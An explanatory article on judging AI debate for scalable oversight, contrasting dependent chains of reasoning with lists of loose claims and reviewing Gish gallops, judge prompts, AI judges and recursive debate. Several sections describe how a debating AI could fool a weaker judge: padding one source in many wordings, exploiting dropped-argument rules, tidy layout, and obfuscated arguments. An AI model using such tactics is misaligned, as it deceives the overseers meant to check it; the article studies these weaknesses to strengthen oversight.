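# Judging argument quality in AI debate: telling a chain of dependent reasoning from a list of loose claims

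## How AI debate is judged, and how a chain of reasoning differs from a list of claims

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who have to check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who could not have settled the question alone reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system. In the original proposal, the judge was a person. Researchers now also use AI judges, which are usually weaker than the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human and AI judges.

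AI debate depends on the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. One debater may build a dependent chain, in which each claim rests on earlier claims, so one false step breaks the argument. Another may produce loose claims, which have little support and little bearing on one another. Both can sound confident, but loose claims take much less effort to produce, so a judge who cannot tell the difference gives debaters a reason to produce them.

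### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The paper suggests telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers would train a system by having copies of it play against each other. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

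The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, a debater who lies is easy to beat, and training should push both sides towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter that could hold in only some settings.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters don't list all the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater who abandons the line of argument, as Alice would by switching to Hawaii, loses because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree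 of points and counterpoints. The debate follows one path through it, and if both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

"AI safety via debate" uses complexity theory, only as an analogy, to make precise what debate aims to achieve. A program H stands in for the judge and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H alone, given a question q, can settle the problems in the class P. If one system may supply a supporting statement x, the condition for "yes" becomes ∃x H(q, x), which covers NP, a class believed to be larger than P. If an opponent may answer with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is believed to cover a larger class still. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable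 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if not. This is some evidence that making a debater commit to one answer matters, but it is weak evidence about judging prose, because a pixel cannot be false and the judge did not have to follow an argument.

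In Irving and colleagues' debate game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalises speakers who leave arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues need their rule because the debate could not narrow to a single line of argument without it. They warn, however, that a judge may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a point made alongside it was misleading. They also consider the rule too harsh on a case that pools many weak pieces of evidence, where losing one piece should do little damage. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. Alternatively, one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the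 other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works when the considerations combine as simply as numbers in a sum, but they are unsure whether it works in other cases.

### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

To test whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything, researchers need a condition without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a condition, called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one of two answers and the judge can question the expert. In their version, the consultant was randomly assigned the correct answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

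In the main experiment, human experts, mostly from New York University's debate team, had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted verbatim from the story. The consultant got double both limits, so the judge faced the same volume of argument per round in either condition. After each round, the judge assigned each answer a probability and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for more. Stopping at 95% on the correct answer loses about 0.07 points, while stopping at 5% loses about 4.3, so an unsure judge does well to accept the 0.05 penalty for another round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference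 disappeared.

Consultancy is easy to beat because a coin flip decides which answer the lone expert must defend, so it argues for a false one half of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried with AI judges, but they suspected that consultancy was a weak baseline. They also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, and found that the judge was equally easy to convince whether that answer was right or wrong.

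*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate mainly with open consultancy, on programming and logic puzzles, and left the opposing debater free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Adding this opponent helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and had no effect in the other two. Cutting the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so on these tasks the benefit came from one independent criticism.

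### Linked, convergent and serial arguments

Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, has terms for the ways premises support a conclusion. In a convergent argument, several premises support one conclusion, and each counts as a reason without the others. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) gives an example from the logician James Freeman: a man's swimming suit is wet, his hair is plastered down, and he is wearing goggles, so he has been swimming.

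If we keep only the wet suit and add the premise that a wet suit means its owner has been swimming, the two premises are linked. They form a single reason, and the conclusion needs both. In a serial argument, the conclusion of one step is a premise for the next. For example, his suit is wet, so he has been swimming, so the pool must be open. A dependent chain in a debate is a serial argument, usually with linked premises at each step.

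A list of loose claims can look like a convergent argument on the page but falls short of one. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives a convergent case against capital punishment: it violates human rights codes, nobody can reverse it if the convict turns out to be innocent, and preventing a repeat of the crime does not require it. Each reason supports the conclusion without depending on the others. Most practical decisions involve independent reasons like these. Hitchcock, following Stephen Thomas and Trudy Govier, describes checking each reason separately for truth and relevance, then weighing those that pass. A judge who marks down every list will mark down convergent arguments as well as padding.

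ICAR's reference entry *Linked Argumentation* gives the philosopher Douglas Walton's view that an opponent can refute a linked argument by showing that one premise is false, but must test each convergent reason separately. The arguer can concede a convergent reason and still carry on, but cannot concede a linked premise. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (Vorobej, 1994) likewise starts from the intuition that linked arguments are especially vulnerable to criticism of a single premise. A debater who reasons in dependent steps is therefore more vulnerable than one who lists assertions, because an opponent can defeat the whole argument by refuting any one step.

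### The Gish gallop

Abusing this advantage in public debate is called a "Gish gallop". The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), after the creationist Duane Gish. She was describing formal debates in which a creationist could speak for 45 minutes or an hour and make far more erroneous claims than a biologist could answer in the time available. A later definition, relayed in 2023 by the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which Scott directed, covers information that is "accurate or not", as long as the opponent has no chance of refuting it in the time available.

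Scott's example shows why asserting takes less time than refuting. The creationist needs only one sentence to say that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The biologist must then explain, to an audience that may know little biology, that Gould was writing about the rate of evolution, that a dispute over its rate is no evidence against its occurrence, and that Gould's authority would not settle the matter anyway. If, for illustration, an assertion takes ten seconds and a proper answer two minutes, ten minutes of assertions would take two hours to answer. Even a good partial answer leaves what Scott calls the "Yeah, but..." reaction, in which listeners accept the biologist's answers but focus on the one claim left unanswered.

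She wrote as a campaigner with long experience of these events, and she did not measure what audiences came away believing. She recommended a narrow topic, with ten minutes for one side, five for the other to rebut, and two for a reply, after which the sides swap roles and repeat the format. She also found radio easier than the stage, because on radio she could interrupt Gish and ask what else would follow if his claim were right.

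Turns in the debate game are already short, but making a weak claim still takes less space than refuting one. The 750 characters that Michael and colleagues allowed would hold roughly ten bare assertions, or a careful answer to one or two. The rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate should defeat a debater who makes many weak claims, because the opponent needs to refute only one. This works only if the judge applies the rule and does not give credit for the claims the opponent left unanswered.

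### What each structure is worth, in numbers

The figures in this table are invented, to show how differently chains and lists behave.

| Invented case | Before any refutation | After one successful refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Five dependent steps, each 90% likely given those before it | 59% that all steps hold | no support left from the chain |
| Ten dependent steps of the same kind | 35% that all steps hold | no support left from the chain |
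| Ten independent reasons, each favouring the conclusion by 1.3 to 1 | 93% for the conclusion | 91% |
| Ten statements that all repeat one such reason | 57% for the conclusion | 50%, if the refutation hits the shared source |

In a chain, the probabilities multiply. If each step has a 0.9 probability of being right, the probability that every step is right is 0.59 for five steps and 0.35 for ten. A long chain of good steps is therefore weaker than it seems. If a step fails, the conclusion may still be true for other reasons, but the chain no longer supports it.

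For the list, the conclusion starts at even odds, 1 to 1. Each of the ten reasons favours it by 1.3 to 1, meaning the evidence is 1.3 times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If the reasons are independent, these ratios multiply to 1.3¹⁰, so the odds become about 13.8 to 1, a probability of 93%. If an opponent shows that one reason is worthless, the other nine still give odds of about 10.6 to 1, or 91%. If all ten statements come from a single source, they count as one reason, and the odds are only 1.3 to 1, or 57%.

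Many weak reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent. A debater who wants to win has an incentive to present one source in ten wordings, and a judge who counts each wording as a separate reason will be 93% confident when the evidence supports only 57%.

Philosophers disagree about whether independent reasons add up at all. According to Hitchcock, John Pollock held that several separate arguments justify a conclusion only as well as the strongest of them does, which would leave the ten reasons at 57%. Pollock answered the objection that two witnesses are better than one by saying that their testimonies then serve as premises of a single argument. Marcin Selinger lets separate arguments accumulate. On his scale, ½ is neutral and two arguments of strengths x and y combine to 2x + 2y − 2xy − 1. Two arguments at ¾ each then give ⅞, where multiplying odds would give 9/10, and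 the ten weak reasons would reach about 88%. Hitchcock regards the dispute as an unresolved clash of intuitions. A debate judge mostly doesn't need to settle it, because even on Pollock's view the judge has to work out which pieces of evidence belong together.

### The deletion test

The usual check for dependence is to delete a claim, leave the rest alone, and ask whether the conclusion still follows. If the claim was a link in a chain, the conclusion no longer follows, but if it was one of several reasons in a convergent argument, the conclusion still follows a little less securely. If deleting the claim changes nothing, it was probably padding.

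Logicians have found this hard to state exactly. Walton collected five versions, which Yu and Zenker review. Some treat the deleted premise as false and others as unproven. Some count premises as linked only if the conclusion loses all support, others if it loses enough that it is no longer acceptable, and one compares the premises' combined strength with their strength taken singly. Thomas's version treats any drop in support as a sign of linkage, so the wet suit and the plastered hair count as linked, though most logicians don't read them that way.

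Other faults affect several versions of the test at once. In the swimmer example, the wet suit has to be good evidence alone on the convergent reading but inadequate alone on the linked reading, where a second premise explains what a wet suit means. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, adds an argument that looks plainly convergent, that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. Both premises are false. If one is deleted, the other still supports nothing because it is false, so the test classes the pair as linked. Yu concludes that analysts should identify an argument's structure before they judge its premises, and proposes to do it by counting the recognised patterns of inference in the argument. Hitchcock gives an example of the opposite failure, an argument that there is no life on Mars because life would make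 its atmosphere unstable, its atmosphere is not unstable, and Mars is an asteroid. The last premise is false, and removing it does not weaken the support for the conclusion.

Hitchcock concludes that running the deletion test requires evaluating the argument, so the label comes too late to guide that evaluation. Goddu (2006), in *Against Making the Linked-Convergent Distinction*, doubts that the label is worth having at all. These are good objections to using deletion to classify arguments, but they matter less for a judge who doesn't need the label and only wants to know how much support the conclusion would lose if a given claim failed. That judge can assume the remaining claims are true for the test, which resolves the air conditioner example.

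The test still has two limits. It can't show that a link is necessary if the debater has supplied it twice, because the judge can remove either copy without weakening the argument, even though the argument needs one of them. The test also requires the judge to see whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining claims, and scalable oversight assumes that the judge is less able to do this than the debaters.

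### Connected, supported, true

Suppose a debater argues that the ferry never sails in fog and that there is fog in the harbour this morning, so the ferry is still at the quay and the parcel on board has not left the island. The argument is connected because its conclusions don't follow without the claim about fog. Whether it is supported is a separate question, which depends on the debater's evidence that there is fog and that the ferry never sails in it. Whether the conclusion is true is a third question. If the morning is clear but the crew is on strike, the argument is still connected and the parcel is still on the island, even though the premise about fog is false.

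Deleting a claim tests only whether it is connected to the others, not whether it is well supported. A fluent debater can write a perfectly connected argument about fog that isn't there, and an honest one can make ten true, well-supported remarks that are unrelated. Recursive debate tries to test support by splitting a disputed claim into smaller ones until the judge can check what is left. Obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, are a problem because they can be connected and look supported at every step.

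Most experiments on debate score only whether the judge reaches the correct answer. The 84% and 74% that Michael and colleagues report are the shares of sessions in which the judge ended up favouring the correct answer. A judge can favour the correct answer after misreading how the steps of the winning argument supported each other, or can follow every step of a well-made argument to the wrong answer. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether the judge understood the argument.

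## The view that a judge with clear criteria can tell them apart

A judge can see whether an argument depends on a claim without knowing whether the claim is true. On this view, a judge with a full transcript and clear criteria can therefore tell a chain of dependent reasoning from a list of loose claims, even on an unfamiliar subject. Unlike the audience at one of Gish's debates, the judge can reread what was said and ask a debater for a missing step. The opponent also has a strong incentive to point out claims that don't support the conclusion.

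Michael and colleagues published a transcript in which a judge did roughly this. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a story called *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A answered that he wanted scapegoats for his own plan, and debater B that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge at first gave B's answer a 70% chance of being right. A pointed out that the Cubans were later arrested, but the judge could not see how buying arms led to an arrest and asked A to explain. A replied that Pashkov had stolen an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car for the authorities to find. B kept quoting more about the sale itself, which nobody disputed. The judge went from 60% to 99% on A's answer, which was correct, because A's evidence came later in the story and B had contested none of it. Michael and colleagues chose this transcript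 because they found it interesting, so it shows that a judge can work this way but doesn't show how often judges do.

### How judges of competitive debates do it

Competitive debate judges have long followed arguments by keeping a "flow", a sheet of shorthand notes that records each argument beside the other side's answer. A gap in the notes means that the opponent "dropped" the argument. In much of American school debating, a dropped argument counts as true for the rest of the round, even if the judge disagrees with it. This convention seems useful for scalable oversight because it keeps the judge's opinions out of the decision and because a judge who knows nothing about the subject can apply it.

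The convention also rewards volume. "Spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading", means delivering arguments so fast that the opponent can't answer them all. Spreading developed in policy debate, a format built around government proposals, and dominated the American school circuit in the 1990s. Spreading and the Gish gallop both exploit the opponent's shortage of time, but the convention entitles a spreading debater to claim the unanswered arguments.

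A dropped claim is more likely to be true if the opponent had room to answer more of the claims. Suppose an opponent faces n claims, has room to examine k of them, chosen at random, and refutes exactly those that are false. A true claim always survives, and a false one survives with probability 1 − k/n. Surviving therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by n/(n − k). If the opponent had room for nine claims out of ten, a surviving claim that began at even odds is now 91% likely to be true. If it had room for only two, the probability is 56%. A real opponent would choose its targets better than this, but a judge who treats every dropped claim as true is assuming that the opponent had room to answer them all.

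Debate communities have responded partly by changing the formats. Public Forum, a two-against-two format on current events, has short speeches. The US National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot* gives each side two four-minute speeches and then a two-minute summary. A team that uses its first eight minutes to list arguments can't repeat them all in two, so it has to choose which to keep. But a slower format doesn't always stay slow. Critics of Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-against-one format, have complained that many students speak too quickly for ordinary educated listeners to understand.

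Another response is to change what the judge scores. The NSDA's *World Schools Debate Ballot* gives style 40% of the score, content 40% and strategy 20%, and discourages speakers from reading their speeches aloud. It also tells judges to mark down a weak argument even if the other team has not exposed it, which is nearly the opposite of the rule on dropped arguments.

If judges mark down unanswered arguments, their own opinions may decide what counts as weak, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve. Organisers have not settled this. The ballot quoted in *Public Forum Debate Judging* tells judges not to intervene and, in the next sentence, to assess the quality of the arguments. *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, an essay on a debate coaches' website, considers a case in which one team asserts, with no evidence, that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, and the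 other team never answers but is otherwise winning. A judge who votes for the second team has intervened. The essay defends that choice but says judges should not invent reasons on a team's behalf.

That distinction is workable in AI debate too. A judge who lacks the knowledge to refute an unsupported claim, or to supply the missing support, can still withhold credit from it.

### Scoring the quality of an argument

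Researchers who study arguments by computer have tried to spell out what "quality" covers. Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, gathered the criteria of earlier theorists into a scheme with three main parts:

- **Cogency** belongs to a single argument. Its premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to draw it.
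- **Effectiveness** is success in persuading the audience. It depends on the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, and arrangement, meaning the order of presentation.
- **Reasonableness** belongs to the argumentation as a whole. It should help settle the issue in a way the audience would accept, and should deal adequately with the counterarguments one would expect.

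The scheme assesses structure mainly through relevance and sufficiency, which both concern the link between premises and conclusion. A Gish gallop scores poorly on sufficiency because most of its claims are unsupported. Arrangement is a weaker test of this link, since a debater can put ten unsupported claims in a tidy order. The scheme has no separate score for whether the conclusion of one argument is a premise of the next, so five cogent steps in a chain could score the same as five cogent independent reasons. This is a minor limitation, because convergent arguments also deserve credit and the judge mainly needs to tell both kinds from padding.

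The scheme doesn't specify how to combine the scores, and the wrong method can favor a gallop. Suppose a judge marks each argument from 1 to 3. If the judge adds the scores, ten weak arguments at 1 total 10, while three strong ones at 3 total only 9. Averaging reverses the result, 1 against 3, but it also penalizes an honest debater who adds a fair fourth reason worth 2, because the average drops from 3 to 2.75. It would be better to ask how much each argument adds to the case for the conclusion, though this is harder than marking each one on a form.

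### What the prompts for AI debates reward

Anyone who runs a debate between AI systems has to write such criteria into prompts, the instructions that the models receive. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) includes an unusually detailed set for debates on policy motions. Three others are useful for comparison: the prompt that Michael and colleagues gave GPT-4 as a debater, the debater prompts in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues), and the judge prompt in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024).

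| Instruction | Given to | Would it reward a Gish gallop? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped arguments count as conceded (Prasad and Nguyen) | Debaters | Yes, for every claim the opponent has no room to answer |
| Explain the links between each core argument and its supporting claims, and never credit an argument twice (Prasad and Nguyen) | Judge | No, if the judge can carry it out |
| Organise the answer into claims, sub-claims and objections (Michael and colleagues) | Debater | Not directly, though a sub-claim can be as unsupported as the claim above it |
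| Points for developing arguments and introducing new ones, deductions for repeats (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*) | Debaters | Yes, as long as the claims differ from one another |
| Consider clarity, evidence, rebuttal, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence (*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*) | Judge | It depends on how the judge weighs persuasiveness against the rest |

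Prasad and Nguyen gave their debaters and judges different rules about unanswered arguments. They told debaters that a dropped argument is conceded. They told judges to first assess the argument's strength as if the opponent had answered it, and then decide how much the lack of an answer mattered. The judges' rule is better, for the reason given above, but a debater who believes the debaters' rule has a motive to add claims.

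Their format left little room for a gallop. An opening speech could contain at most three arguments, each with a claim, a piece of evidence or a principle, and an explanation of how that support proves the claim. The rebuttal had three slots, each starting with an exact quotation from the opponent, so there was a slot for every opening argument. The cap on arguments probably does more to prevent a gallop than any of the criteria, because it works even if the judge applies them poorly.

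Prasad and Nguyen told the judges to put every argument in its strongest possible form and look for the most charitable reading. This is fair to a compressed but sound argument, but a judge who reads a bare assertion this way may supply the support that the debater left out. They guard against this to some extent by letting judges consider an unstated assumption only if the argument clearly and necessarily implies it.

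Kenton and colleagues never awarded the points they promised debaters. Their judge's prompt didn't mention points or deductions and only told the judge to choose the correct answer based on the evidence presented. Because they prompted their debaters rather than training them, the promise could affect a debater only as an instruction. Training debaters on those points would be more worrying, because they would get points for starting a new argument as well as for developing one, and starting one usually takes less work. The deduction for repeats would stop a debater from presenting one source in ten different wordings only if the scorer noticed that all ten came from the same source.

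Michael and colleagues treated unanswered objections differently again. In their debates, which had a human judge, the GPT-4 debater could ignore an objection, and the opponent could keep raising it if it was important. An unanswered objection therefore mattered only if the opponent thought it was worth repeating, and under a word limit, repeating it leaves a galloper less room for other claims.

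According to *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, the symmetry of the game makes the evaluation fair however strong or weak the judge is. That is reasonable for ranking two models, because both face the same judge, but it doesn't carry over to finding the truth. If a weak judge favours volume, both debaters have an equal chance to exploit that, and the one who is better at piling up loose claims may win.

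The detailed judge prompt did not produce consistent verdicts. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between different models and gave each debate to six AI judges, two copies each of three models. All six judges agreed in 23 debates (38.3%), one dissented in 11, two dissented in 19, and the jury split evenly in 7. Six judges flipping coins would all agree only about 3% of the time, so the judges were responding to something in the debates. But the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, even though Prasad and Nguyen had tried to balance the motions. The same debate could also get different verdicts when judged again. Prasad and Nguyen decided not to base their main findings on the jury's verdicts.

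This is modest evidence against the view that criteria are enough. Some of the debates may have been close, and policy motions have no answer key. Prasad and Nguyen also did not test judges with a shorter prompt on the same debates, so the instructions about links and double counting may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

### AI judges scoring whole speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison with human raters. It uses 631 opening speeches, averaging 614 words, on 76 topics from an earlier IBM project to build a debating machine. Expert human debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and six automatic methods had produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues asked 23 AI models the same question.

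They measured agreement in two ways. First, they took pairs of human raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater with a model, and checked how well the two sets of scores matched after correcting for chance. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B did better than that. Second, they compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Larger models generally did better on both measures, and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also lagged. The two measures sometimes disagreed. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B on the first and lower on the second.

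The strong judges ranked speeches much as people did but scored them more harshly. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, close to the human raters. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, nearly two points lower than people did. Exaggerating the gap between good and bad speeches does no harm when the judge only has to pick a winner, but it matters more if a developer trains on the scores.

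The most interesting speeches for telling chains from lists come from two of the automatic methods, which simply joined separate arguments written by crowd workers. They are the nearest thing in the collection to lists of loose claims, but each item was a real argument for the topic, so "convergent argument without transitions" describes them better. Relative to human raters, the strong judges were less harsh on at least one of these sources than on speeches written entirely by a machine. This difference doesn't show whether the judges noticed the missing connections, because the speeches also differed in wording, polish and the strength of individual arguments. Each speech got only one overall score, and the prompt contained no criteria for structure.

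AI judges may also mistake tidy layout for structure. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five of their judges rated these above speeches by human experts. The GPT-4.1 speeches had neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human ones were transcripts of people talking. Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the preference, but no human raters scored the new speeches. A debater that learned to number its points and finish with a summary could look well organised to such a judge even if none of its points supported another.

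This collection contains only opening speeches, so the judges never had to follow an argument through rebuttals. A debate judge has to notice when a later reply removes a premise that an earlier speech relied on. Sternlicht and colleagues leave that problem open.

Using several AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues found no improvement from combining the stronger judges. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition on argument technology, used a panel of AI judges to score debate on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation: say as much as is needed and no more, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. A Gish gallop breaks most of these maxims. The judges often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some came from the same model family, but their consensus did not reliably match the competition's official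 scores. The largest gap was on Quality, the maxim about truth and evidence. Agreement among judges can therefore make a panel look reliable even though its scores are least informative about whether claims have support.

### Checklists for judges

A checklist could help if judges can recognise structure but often fail to look for it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) propose one in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, after a detective-story experiment in which only 30% of participants identified the side that was using a manipulative style. Before choosing a winner, judges would assess the evidence behind each case, the validity of its logic and its responses to counterarguments. The idea comes from courtrooms and from the scoring sheets of competitive debate. Liu and colleagues report that such measures have made decisions more consistent between courtroom judges,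 which is welcome, although judges who agree can still make the same mistake.

In Liu and colleagues' data, participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who focused on other factors, such as motive. This is some reason to think the checklist could help, but careful readers may simply be more likely to mention physical evidence, in which case telling everyone to look for it would achieve little. Liu and colleagues did not test the checklist and say it needs further evaluation.

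The closest existing tests are not very encouraging. In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the AI judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments before answering, and this made little difference to accuracy. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked their judges for a sentence or two of justification before the score, agreement with people improved slightly for most of the larger models and got worse for some of the smaller ones. But a request for an explanation is much vaguer than a list of things to check, and the judges in both cases were models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may follow a detailed checklist more faithfully.

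Some useful checklist items would not require the judge to recognise structure. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of their judges' mistakes, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters could not challenge the judge's final reasoning. Anyone could follow a rule to hear one more round after switching, and it would cover many of these cases.

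To test whether a checklist helps with structure in particular, a study would need two versions of the same debate, matched in length and number of claims, with the links between claims removed from one. None of these studies did that. Michael and colleagues did collect a second measure that such a test could use. After each session, the debaters rated from 1 to 5 whether the judge had decided for the right reasons.

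## The view that the judge should rule on one step at a time

Even with a checklist, the judge has to assess a whole debate. Recursive debate removes most of that work by having the debaters narrow their disagreement round by round until only one small claim or inference remains. Whoever wins that point wins the debate. Its supporters want to rely on the rules, rather than the judge's ability to see structure, to separate a dependent chain from a list of loose claims.

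### How a recursive debate runs

In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, the debaters followed one line of argument but could say what they liked at each turn. Recursive debate prescribes the moves:

1. A debater makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The debater commits to each subclaim, and also to the inference that the claim follows from them.
2. The opponent disputes one subclaim, or disputes the inference.
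3. Both sides set everything else aside, and the disputed point becomes the subject of the next round.
4. They repeat this until the judge can check the disputed point directly, or until they reach an agreed limit on rounds.

Supporters and critics of debate have argued online over an example about a perpetual-motion machine. An inventor claims to have a box that produces electricity for ever, and a colleague has to convince their boss, who doesn't know the physics, that it can't. The inventor plugs something in and it runs, which the boss finds very convincing. Under recursive rules, the colleague could offer three subclaims: energy only changes form and never appears from nothing, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of energy. She would also commit to the inference from these subclaims that the box can't produce electricity for ever.

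If the inventor disputes the first subclaim, the other two drop out of the debate. The colleague then splits the disputed subclaim again: experimenters have tested the principle many times, the results favour it, physicists overwhelmingly accept it, and together these facts justify great confidence in it. The inventor might dispute the results. After a few more rounds, the two sides may be predicting different outcomes for a single experiment, which the boss can run. The boss may never learn why perpetual motion is impossible. Supporters accept this because they want a correct verdict and don't need the judge to understand the whole subject.

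Critics doubt that the debate would ever get that far. No practical number of experiments covers every possible machine, so the colleague needs abstract ideas such as entropy to get from experiments to a general law. A judge who can't follow any explanation of energy can't rule on the subclaims about it. Supporters reply that they would keep the gap between debaters and judge small enough for explanation to work, given plenty of time. That requirement restricts the method, because the rules reduce how much the judge has to check, but the judge still has to understand the part that remains.

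A long dependent chain doesn't need one round for every step. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater can state the conclusion of the first half of the argument and let the opponent choose which half to dispute. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so ten rounds reduce a chain of 1,024 elementary steps to a single step, and twenty rounds do the same for a chain of about a million.

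Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the prime numbers up to some huge number. A debater who gives a false total must also give a false count for at least one half of the range. The opponent identifies that half, the debater splits it in two, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and check whether that last number is prime.

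The judge may be able to rule on the last step even without knowing all the words in it. In another of their examples, the debaters are checking a proof thousands of pages long. They agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree only about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who couldn't define any of these terms can still see that its uniqueness follows from the points they agree on.

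Halving works only if the opponent knows which half contains the mistake. An opponent who had to guess every time would reach a single false step in one debate out of 1,024. Obfuscated arguments exploit this weakness, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to fix it.

### Why loose claims fail at the inference

Suppose a debater supports a conclusion with ten loose claims, all of them true. The opponent can grant all ten and dispute the inference. The judge then only has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the claims. The opponent's reply would be just as short against a hundred claims, so a debater gains nothing from the volume of a Gish gallop.

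The inventor's demonstration fails in this way. The box does produce some electricity, and the colleague can accept that while disputing the step from "it is producing electricity now" to "it will do so for ever". Plugging in more appliances would not make that step any stronger.

If the debater adds an eleventh claim, that the first ten establish the conclusion, the opponent can dispute that too, because it restates the disputed inference. The only good answer is to supply the missing reasons, and doing so starts to build a real argument.

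Setting undisputed claims aside differs from the school-debate convention on dropped arguments because the opponent has to answer only one subclaim. The opponent still has to examine them all, which is a burden if the debater can write a thousand, so the rules also need to cap the number of subclaims per round.

In the last round, the judge still has to recognize when a set of true statements doesn't support the conclusion. But judging one inference between short statements, with an opponent explaining what is wrong with it, should be much easier than finding the same gap in a long transcript.

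### When several reasons support one conclusion

Convergent arguments are harder to fit into these rules, because refuting one reason could defeat an argument that has nine other good ones. The debater therefore has to state how many reasons are enough. If a debater offers ten reasons and says that any six would be enough, refuting one doesn't defeat the argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a protocol. In its example, a debater called Alice defends a statistical assumption by arguing that most published papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and Alice says this is true of two thirds of the papers. If it is not true of most papers, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of them all, which is at least a quarter of those she counted in favour. Her opponent, Bob,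 therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one of her supporting papers at random.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, he can skip that search and win immediately by showing that her claim is too sensitive to single errors.

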